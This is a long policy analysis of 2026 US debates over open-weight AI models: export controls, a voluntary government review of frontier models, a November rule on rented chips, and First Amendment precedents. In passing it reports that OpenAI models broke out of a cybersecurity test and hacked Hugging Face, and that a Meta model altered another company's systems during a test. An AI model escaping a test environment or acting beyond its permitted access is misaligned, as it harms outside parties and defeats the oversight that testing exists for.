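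Larger companies joined the campaign on July 24, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to oppose a ban and share an open letter. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by August 3, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use, and that unlawful extraction from closed models should be addressed through targeted legal measures.

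The letter did not mention China or Chinese models. Its signatories opposed premature restrictions on open models in general, a position that a developer of American open models could support while welcoming a Chinese competitor's exit from the market. The startups were more specific because many of them depended on the cheaper Chinese models.

The companies gained a practical example in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Uren, when Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, their safeguards blocked the work because the real attack commands looked dangerous. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, without sending sensitive data to an outside provider. Running a model without a provider's safeguards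 would also help an attacker.

David Sacks, Trump's outside AI adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate open competition. A source close to the administration told Axios that those labs or their allies proposed banning open-source models every three to five months. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said he had taken no part in conversations with officials about banning Chinese open models. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category. It wanted chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

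The administration did not formally reject a ban. Kratsios had already said the government supported open AI development, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested this position would let it punish Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models. By August 5, policy toward Chinese models was still "far from resolved", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The September advisory named the accused companies but had no power to stop Americans from using their models.

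### Whether open weights discourage investment

Ball made an economic case against relying on open weights in a July 17 post on X, which onusoz (2026) reproduced. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter spending on the data centers and chips that further progress requires. He thought that if they came to dominate, the state would probably provide AI as a public service, which he called "full AI communism".

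His first point is stronger when open models follow closed ones quickly. Suppose a company spends $6 billion developing a model and earns $1 billion a month from it, after running costs, until an equally good free model appears. The company makes a $1 billion profit if that takes seven months, but loses $2 billion if it takes four. Uren cites an estimate by British government testers that the best open-weight models were then four to seven months behind closed ones, depending on the task.

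Stout answered that cheaper models would not necessarily stop investment. Linux, a free operating system, copied many functions of Windows and macOS, yet became the foundation of Android and much of the cloud-computing business. Companies can earn money from data, applications or services that work with a free product. Stout also saw a contradiction in Ball's argument, because if the best closed models remain valuable, customers will keep paying for them, and free models will not eliminate the investment needed to build closed ones.

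A closed model can be very valuable for a few months and still not earn back its cost, so there need not be a contradiction. The Linux comparison also has limits, because many companies can improve an operating system gradually, while an AI developer may have to spend billions before it knows how good its model will be. But Ball's prediction of state control goes further than his economic argument supports. Nvidia has a commercial reason to give away models, because their users need chips, and other companies may have similar reasons.

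Ball, who did not call for a ban, expected officials to find that their best strategy was to create enough regulatory risk to make banks and other regulated businesses avoid Chinese models. For instance, an agency could issue a bulletin about possible backdoors, and the warning "needn't be that well justified". He would have avoided frightening the large cloud companies, since startups might then turn to less trustworthy hosts. Stout called this protectionism without the usual burden of proving unfair trade. Poorly supported government warnings would also make it harder for companies to recognize a real backdoor.

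Ball thought K3 made the world slightly, but not noticeably, more dangerous, and said he might personally accept the release of a model at that level. He expected later open models to pose much greater dangers. Stout wanted to leave open models available and have companies that provide access to models detect misuse, because they can see accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of requests. Such monitoring could help stop distillation of a hosted model such as Fable, but it would not help against someone running K3 privately, since no provider would see the requests.

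### The voluntary review of closed models

While the dispute over Chinese models continued, the White House was designing a review of advanced American models. President Trump had ordered the review on June 2, ten days before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to finish two tasks within 60 days.

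The first was to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold for designating a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would decide which models met it. The second was to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would then choose which partners received early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

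The order did not mention open weights. It stated that nothing in the section creating the review authorized a mandatory license for developing, publishing or distributing AI models. This did not prevent the June 12 letter, because Commerce relied on export powers outside that section and the order left agencies' existing authority intact.

Officials presented the finished framework to companies on August 4 but did not publish it. People briefed on it told Axios that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that posed national security risks, but that it did not clearly define either condition. Developers would have to keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, limit employees' access and record who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions.

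The framework excluded open models and said that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, by Ramkumar (2026), describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering open models made by American companies. The difference probably matters little, because Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. Joseph Hoefer, the government relations strategist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

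It is less clear how the framework treats an American model whose developer has promised to publish the weights but has not yet done so. The clause about released models does not apply yet. The exclusion might apply if officials classify a model by its planned release, but a developer could then avoid the review and later decide not to publish. The published accounts do not cover how officials would handle this.

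The exclusion was also provisional. Officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that an exempt model might face review if its capabilities advanced sharply. Neither report gave a threshold or a decision date.

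On September 9, Axios reported that the final framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models, although the Hugging Face attack had involved one. Officials had not let companies photograph the document, so those following it had to rely on memory. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

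### Reasons for the exclusion, compared with January 2025

In January 2025, BIS gave a legal reason and a judgment about risk for leaving published weights uncontrolled. The White House gave no public reason for excluding open models in August 2026. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested two: users can remove an open model's safeguards, which makes a safety review less useful, and an exemption might encourage American companies to publish more models that compete with Chinese ones.

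The legal reason from 2025, that published weights already fell outside the EAR, did not apply to the review. Testing a model before publication would not have been an export control or a restriction on the published file, so the White House could have invited developers of open models to submit them for voluntary testing.

The suggestion about safeguards is also limited because the executive order called for tests of cyber capabilities, which testers can measure with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI had done before releasing gpt-oss. A test before publication is arguably more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer cannot recall published weights.

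Competition with China is a more convincing explanation. BIS had emphasized the benefits of open weights to researchers and small companies, while officials in 2026 also wanted American models to become the world's default. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, and argued that restricting American open releases would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models. Voluntary testing would burden companies much less than a restriction, although a 30-day wait could still matter to a company trying to overtake a competitor.

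BIS had also based its judgment about risk on open models being weaker than closed ones. K3 made that harder to claim in general, but less so for hacking, the subject of the new review. American and British government testers found in July that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other leading models. That result could have justified leaving K3-level models out of the review for the time being, but not exempting every later open model regardless of its abilities.

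### Neither banned nor exempt

Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown University professor writing in Tech Policy Press, agreed with the companies that banning open models was a terrible idea. But he thought their campaign had gone too far by helping to win an exemption from safety review. He pointed to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's internal systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy saw no reason why publishing them should excuse that version from the same testing.

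MacCarthy would require testing of both open and closed models and ban those that failed. To enforce a ban on an open model, the government could act against companies that distribute or host it, such as Hugging Face and the large cloud providers. He acknowledged that some people would still obtain the weights but argued that governments ban other harmful things despite imperfect enforcement.

This would probably stop most businesses from using a banned model, but it would be much less effective against a well-equipped criminal group or government abroad. Testing a model before publication would avoid that problem if its developer were in the United States. For models such as K3, MacCarthy looked to cooperation with China, starting with talks on AI safety planned for September. He thought the United States would have more leverage in those talks if every model had to pass a US safety review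 to enter the American market.

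## Autumn 2026: controls applied before weights are published

By September 2026 the administration had briefly restricted two closed models and excluded open ones from its voluntary review, but it had no way to control weights that were already public. That month, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argued that export controls could still work if applied at the right chokepoints. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened controls on the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a point of control that comes long before publication.

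### Where export law can reach a model before its release

Before anyone can download a model, its developer has to get chips, train the model and upload its weights. BIS has some power at each stage.

| Stage | What BIS could control | Legal basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Shipments of advanced chips | Existing chip controls | Smuggling, and chips made in China |
| Renting chips | Chips in data centers that serve companies from arms-embargoed countries | Section 744.24 of the EAR, added in November 2026 | Small rentals and hidden customers |
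| Learning from a closed model's answers | Foreigners' hosted access | The powers Commerce cited to Anthropic in June | No court has ruled that access is an export, and users can open false accounts |
| Sharing weights before release | Transfers abroad and release to foreign staff | The EAR's general coverage of unpublished technology, plus a letter to the developer | Mostly limited to developers in the United States |
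| Uploading the weights | Making the file available abroad | Disputed | The EAR exclude the weights once they are public |

American developers are most exposed at the later stages, because BIS could send one a letter like the one Anthropic received before the developer publishes its weights. BIS might have some support for applying such a letter to the upload itself. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has long interpreted "export" to include making software available for download outside the United States. The exclusion for published software and the free-speech objections would still be obstacles.

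Chinese developers are more exposed at the earlier stages. The November rule removed entry 4E091, and the special provision for weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips depended on it. A model that Moonshot trains in Thailand is now probably outside the EAR even before its release, so BIS has to act on the hardware.

The stage at which a control applies also affects how precisely the government can target it. Testers can examine finished models and hold back only the dangerous ones, but a limit on chips applies before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. It therefore delays a model that is good at translation as much as one that is good at hacking.

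### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese AI companies needed a license to import advanced American chips, but they could rent the same chips in other countries because BIS had long treated cloud computing as outside the EAR. In *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (November 6, 2026), Hess described Moonshot's search for rented capacity in Europe as an attempt to use this loophole.

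BIS closed much of it ten days later, in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19. The new section 744.24 requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

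The rule controls the chip, so it avoids the question of whether cloud access is an export. Suppose a data center in Johor, Malaysia, lawfully bought its chips in 2025 and signs a large Chinese customer in 2027. The chips don't move, but their end use changes, which can count as a transfer. The operator therefore needs a license, even if it was not a party to the original sale.

#### How much computing is "significant"

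The threshold is a total processing performance, or TPP, of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a high-end chip introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold, or a few hundred chips of the newer Blackwell generation.

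At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. They could repeat the training of the model underlying DeepSeek's R1, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, in roughly four months. Reaching the 10^26 operations at which 4E091 began would take more than ten years. A Chinese startup could therefore still rent enough chips in one place to train a model like R1, which surprised Washington in January 2025, but not one near the 2026 frontier.

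Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't necessarily keep a customer under the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A customer with 500 H100s at each of two linked sites would have about 15,800,000 TPP and exceed the threshold. Building the chips into a foreign-made server would not exempt them from the controls either, because the EAR's usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of US content does not apply.

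Data centers that already supplied such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, and may face export restrictions themselves if they continue without one. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS makes contestable claims about whether some earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal, which could worry operators who thought they were following the law.

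Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still change the threshold or the way it counts linked sites.

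### Whether the rule would delay open-weight models

BIS wrote that it wanted to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. It didn't distinguish between companies that publish their weights and those that don't. The rule matters for open weights because China's leading developers publish many of their models. It would delay their releases only if they lost access to rented chips, failed to replace them, and trained their next models later as a result.

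#### The loss of rented chips

Early evidence suggests that Chinese companies are losing computing capacity. In the week BIS announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

Rental prices give a rough idea of the deal's size. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) included an index price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, they could perform about 7.5 × 10^25 that year, more than 20 times what DeepSeek used for the model underlying R1. The deal was large enough to matter for model training, even though Moonshot may have negotiated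 a different price and would have used some of the chips to serve customers.

The index price had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, and data centers in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. Both are consistent with a real loss of business, although the price could have fallen for other reasons and the period began before the rule.

Companies can keep some of their overseas capacity by using it for work that can be split among sites. Training one large model across unconnected sites is difficult because the chips must exchange data constantly. Answering users' questions, running small experiments and generating training data are easier to divide. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated data centers for this work, stay below the threshold at each, and reserve its chips in China for the main training run.

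It could also hide behind an intermediary. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of Alibaba. The rule covers indirect access and requires data centers to investigate who owns and controls their customers, but a customer can add another layer of ownership.

#### Chinese chips as a replacement

Moonshot's behavior suggests that Chinese chips were not an adequate substitute for Nvidia's in 2026. In July, it stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscriptions because it lacked computing power (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). It then looked for Nvidia chips in Europe and Indonesia. A company that could easily get enough good chips at home would have had less reason to take the legal and political risk of looking abroad.

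BIS tried to limit one kind of substitution in the same rule. Foreign chip factories and packaging companies have to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest controls, and the rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a restricted country. That makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its chip designs made abroad, but it doesn't prevent companies from switching to chips made in China. If Moonshot and its competitors can no longer rent from Johor, they will have more reason to buy from Huawei and adapt their software to its chips, which could weaken the rule's effect after a few years.

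#### From fewer chips to later models

The most direct estimate of the delay comes from unnamed people familiar with the companies, cited by The Business Times. They said Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power. This is a worst-case forecast, because Moonshot may keep some capacity below the threshold and some of its suppliers may get licenses. However, Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reported that the next model would be significantly larger than K3, so Moonshot needed more computing power than it already had.

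More efficient training is the main reason to expect a shorter delay. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that developers are adapting, citing DeepSeek as an example. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which extends an older 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a redesign lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If the number of parameters used for each token shrank in proportion to the total, training on the same amount of text would take roughly a third as much computing as it would for those larger models.

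More efficient training methods shorten the delay but do not necessarily eliminate it. A developer that lost half its chips after planning a training run could wait until better methods halved the number of operations required. The length of that wait depends on how fast methods improve. One column of the table assumes that the requirement falls to a third each year. The other uses the 60-fold yearly improvement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested might be possible for developers who are catching up.

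| Computing power left | Delay if the requirement falls to a third each year | Delay if it falls 60-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 months | 2 months |
| A quarter | 15 months | 4 months |
| A tenth | 25 months | 7 months |

The developer could also run its remaining chips for longer. A three-month run would take six months on half the chips. Moonshot's reported estimate of a doubling is about what one would expect if training took up most of the time between releases and the company lost half its computing power and did nothing to adapt. It will presumably adapt, so a doubling looks closer to the upper end of the likely effect than the middle, unless the company loses much more than half of its computing power.

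Delaying an open-weight release doesn't change when a closed developer would have reached the same level of ability, so each month of delay adds a month to the open-weight lag. But the rule is only one of the new obstacles. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. A source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and that the computing restrictions could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also reported that Chinese developers were facing both problems at once. If GLM-5.5 is released in March, the length of the delay alone won't show how much the rule contributed.

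#### What a longer release interval does to the lag

Doubling the time between releases less than doubles the lag. Suppose Moonshot is the only important open-weight developer, and each of its models is four months behind the best closed ones at release. With a release every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next one, and averages seven. With a release every year, the lag grows from four months to sixteen and averages ten.

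The increase would be smaller if other developers released comparable models between Moonshot's releases. If Moonshot and an equally good competitor each released a model once a year, six months apart, the lag would again peak at ten months. But Chinese competitors face the same rule and may slow down at the same time. American and European developers do not face this end-use control, so a strong model from Meta, for example, could shorten the lag no matter how many chips Moonshot lost.

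In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind their competitors. British government testers had estimated in the summer that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind. A nine-month gap would give defenders and government testers two to five more months of warning, which they could use to prepare.

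#### A new reason to publish

The rule might also make Chinese developers more likely to publish the models they do train, because a developer that can't rent enough hardware to serve its customers can publish the weights and let customers use their own hardware. If Moonshot rents a large cluster in Singapore to host K3 for customers across Asia, the data center needs a license. Section 744.24 does not apply if an Australian bank downloads K3 and runs it on its own chips, because the bank's data center is not supplying a Chinese company.

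Moonshot published K3 about a week after it stopped taking subscriptions, but it had published earlier Kimi models too, so the shortage may not have been the reason. Publishing a model also reduces the hosting income a developer would use to pay for the next one. Tight limits on rented chips could therefore lead developers to publish more models in the short term but result in fewer strong models later.

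### Beijing's decision about open weights

Besides American chip controls, these releases face possible limits from Beijing. China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). The strictest option was barring public release. Beijing has also announced draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes as a potential shift away from China's long support for open-weight models.

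President Xi Jinping had encouraged open source in a speech on July 17, and some observers took this as a decision to keep publishing model weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought they were reading too much into one line. Xi also called in the speech for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Chinese policy has long required both development and security. Webster concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

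American chip controls could push that decision in either direction. A government short of computing power may want to keep its best models for domestic companies so that foreign competitors don't benefit from its scarce chips. But it may value free models more if they are the cheapest way to win users abroad. In that case, Beijing could protect open releases even if the controls slowed Chinese training.

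### Effects on other countries

The rule also limits what some other countries can build themselves. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports.

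A Brazilian company that wants 1,000 chips to adapt an open-weight model to Portuguese legal documents needs a US license to import them. An American cloud company can send the same chips to its own data center in São Paulo without a license and rent them to the Brazilian company. The work can go ahead, but the Brazilian company then depends on an American cloud provider, which reduces the independence that attracts many foreign buyers to open weights.

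BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia planned to alert its data centers to companies on US blacklists. Losing Chinese customers may harm Malaysia less than losing access to American chips.

Countries that adopt foreign open models must also consider where the next version will come from. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will never have the resources to build frontier models and will instead adapt open ones to local languages and laws. Many have used Chinese models. If American chip controls slow the development of those models while Beijing restricts their release, these users could keep the copies they have but would fall further behind. They would need another supplier, which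 gives the United States a reason to encourage its own companies to publish open models.

Chinese companies might lose more in services than in influence over models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares their strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications: they give the weights away, sell products and services around them, and profit from the resulting dependence. The November rule does not restrict free downloads of the weights, but it makes it harder for a Chinese cloud company to run large services on American chips in other countries. Such a company could use Chinese chips instead, which would tie its customers more closely to Chinese hardware.

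Restrictions can also move risk instead of reducing it. People who lose a legitimate way to use a capable model may turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips or hosts that don't monitor misuse. This objection is strongest against a ban on using published models, since the files would still circulate. It is weaker against a limit on large Chinese training runs, because people could still download everything published so far. But BIS may know less about training on smuggled or Chinese-made chips than about training in a Malaysian data center that reports to it.

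One proposed alternative is to build safeguards into the hardware. For example, a chip could produce a cryptographic record of the software it runs, so an inspector could check a training run without seeing the company's data. Countries with few chips might then keep their access in return for verification. But the safeguards would work only on chips that had them, so they would do little to stop someone from fine-tuning a published model on ordinary hardware.

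### Bills on chips

By April 2026 a House committee had advanced several export control bills, and the Chip Security Act was still pending, according to Chatham House. As introduced in 2025, the act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved somewhere it should not be.

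Location checks would help against smuggling but not against remote access, because a chip that Alibaba rents in Johor is where its paperwork places it. The act and the November rule would therefore complement each other, since BIS could use location data to find chips smuggled into China and section 744.24 to control who used chips that stayed outside the country.

The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January but had not become law by August, addresses rented computing more directly. BIS has now shown that it can regulate much of the computing rental business without the bill by attaching the license requirement to the chips. But section 744.24 applies when someone exports or reexports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. It does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia from an American provider that bought and installed them there.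 The bill would let BIS require a license for that access too, including when the customer plans to publish the model it trains.

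## Whether the Constitution allows a license requirement for publishing weights

A license requirement for posting weights would raise a free speech question that rules on chips do not, because an American developer would need the government's permission before posting a file publicly. The First Amendment protects speech and the press, and courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission in advance. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, wrote that a series of Supreme Court rulings had left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The nearest precedents are older and come from lower courts, where three Americans sued in the 1990s over licenses for encryption software.

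### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints the source code of many encryption methods. The department let him export the book but classified a disk with the same code as a munition. In 1996 a federal district judge in Washington ruled against Karn. The judge assumed that the code was speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which a rule passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts little more speech than it has to. He found that officials controlled the disk because of what it could do, regardless of the ideas it contained. The Commerce Department then took over export controls on commercial encryption, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the speech question.

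Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper, two short programs and a set of English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a license to export any of them, though it later dropped its claim to the paper. Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to make a political point. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, a common tool for checking data, and he wanted to show how easily anyone could turn a hash function into encryption. His code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

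In August 1997 a district judge barred the government from enforcing the rules against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but she suspended her order during the appeal (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The two judges in the majority reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code can also control a computer directly, but the majority rejected the idea that "even one drop" of such functionality could cancel constitutional protection. The majority expressly left open whether object code, the compiled form, deserved the same treatment.

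That victory stopped being precedent on September 30, 1999, when the court withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Commerce relaxed its rules for public source code in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but a judge dismissed his case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him.

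Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Commerce told him that four of his five programs fell under its export controls on encryption. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print without a license, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. The district court ruled that the code was more functional than expressive. The Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code and that judges should consider its function later, when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them directly. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met that test, and sent the case back because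 Commerce had just changed them.

Of the three cases, only *Junger* produced an appellate ruling that still stands on source code as speech, and that ruling binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

### Permission in advance

A prior restraint stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional, partly because people who need a license tend to censor themselves. The Ninth Circuit found signs of this among encryption vendors, who had told the National Research Council that their dependence on the regulators gave them reason to keep quiet about their complaints over export controls.

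The court found two faults in the encryption rules. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard so loose that it hardly limited them. The rules also lacked the procedural safeguards that the Supreme Court had set out in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship:

1. The restraint may last only for a short period fixed in advance.
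2. The applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The censor has to go to court to suppress the speech, and has to prove its case there.

The encryption rules failed the first two safeguards. Agencies had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Commerce had only to decide internal appeals within "a reasonable time". The regulations ruled out judicial review. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) pointed out that a would-be exporter could go to court on almost no ground except a constitutional violation. Judges disagreed about whether the third safeguard applied to every licensing scheme, and the Ninth Circuit did not need to decide.

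In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large gatherings in its parks without all the *Freedman* safeguards, because the permit rules did not depend on what anyone said there. Officials still needed adequate standards, and applicants still needed effective review in court.

The government can also defend a prior restraint by proving that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, in the words of a 1971 opinion in the Pentagon Papers case. The government did not try to meet that standard in *Bernstein*. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case when a newspaper published similar information. A general-purpose model would rarely pose such a certain and immediate danger, though one that reliably guided novices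 through making a pathogen might.

### Gun design files

The next major dispute involved files more like weights, because people wanted them mainly for what a machine could do with them. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, posted designs for a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The State Department told the company to take them down while the department decided whether posting them required an export license. The company complied and sued in 2015.

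A district judge refused to let the company repost the files while the case continued, and in 2016 a divided federal appeals court in New Orleans agreed. The majority compared the harm from a mistake in either direction, without deciding whether the files were speech. Waiting would lose the company time if it later won, but any files it posted in the meantime would stay in circulation permanently, even if it lost. The dissenting judge thought the government was imposing an unlawful prior restraint.

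The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. Several states then persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the release. Commerce later took over the controls and kept jurisdiction over files that are ready to print. The litigation over the federal controls produced no final ruling on whether the files were speech.

The appeals court's reasoning would help the government at the start of a case about weights, because published weights, like published gun designs, can't be recalled. But delay would hurt an AI developer more than it hurt Defense Distributed. A pistol design is still useful after two years of litigation, while a model that ranked among the best when the case began would probably be obsolete.

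### Whether weights are speech

Lawyers distinguish whether the First Amendment covers an activity from whether the government has good enough reasons to restrict it. Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, argued that coverage should presumptively extend to all speech acts, according to *Encryption Source Code* (2000), a law journal essay. Much of the disagreement over weights is about whether the First Amendment covers publishing them.

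Several groups told NTIA during its 2024 study that the First Amendment would protect the sharing of weights. The Abundance Institute argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict publishing and using open models. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about social media companies' editorial choices. He argues that AI companies make similar choices when they select training data, set a model's goals and design its guardrails.

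Barthold's argument is about a model's outputs, but a developer could extend it to the weights, which record the results of the developer's choices. The extended argument fits a finished chatbot better than a model trained to predict protein sequences. It is also weaker after release, because users who remove the guardrails replace the developer's choices with their own.

*Moody* gives mixed support. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* observes that almost every Justice in that case questioned whether using AI tools counts as protected speech, at least for social media feeds.

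An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues more broadly that language models are models of expressive activity and therefore "pure speech". A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The essay concedes that the point is contestable.

The encryption plaintiffs won because programmers read source code, and the opposing argument is that people do not read weights in the same way. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. No person writes them, and an expert who opened the file would see billions of numbers. A developer can explain its methods by publishing a paper and the training code without the weights. *Constitutional Law and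 AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of litigation risks, similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that even a model's outputs are not protected speech, because a chatbot can produce countless opinions that neither its maker nor its user holds. If he is right, developers cannot get protection for the weights by pointing to the text the model generates.

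Weights could count as speech even if they resemble object code. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York treated both the source code and the object code of a DVD-copying program as speech, but it upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting the program because the order targeted what the program did. Researchers also study weights to learn how models work, although they do so mostly by running software on them. Under existing cases, weights look more like a product than a publication, but a court could find them expressive enough to require some justification from the government.

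### When the purpose of the rule matters

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It denies that a model's outputs are communications between people, but accepts that a law regulating weights could sometimes be unconstitutional. Salib would apply less demanding review when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. On this view, the government's reason for refusing a license largely determines how closely a court examines the refusal.

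| Reason for refusing a license | Probable review, if weights have some protection |
|---|---|
| The model can break into computer networks by itself | Intermediate scrutiny, because the objection is to what the software does |
| The model explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen | Disputed, because the harm depends on information that a person reads |
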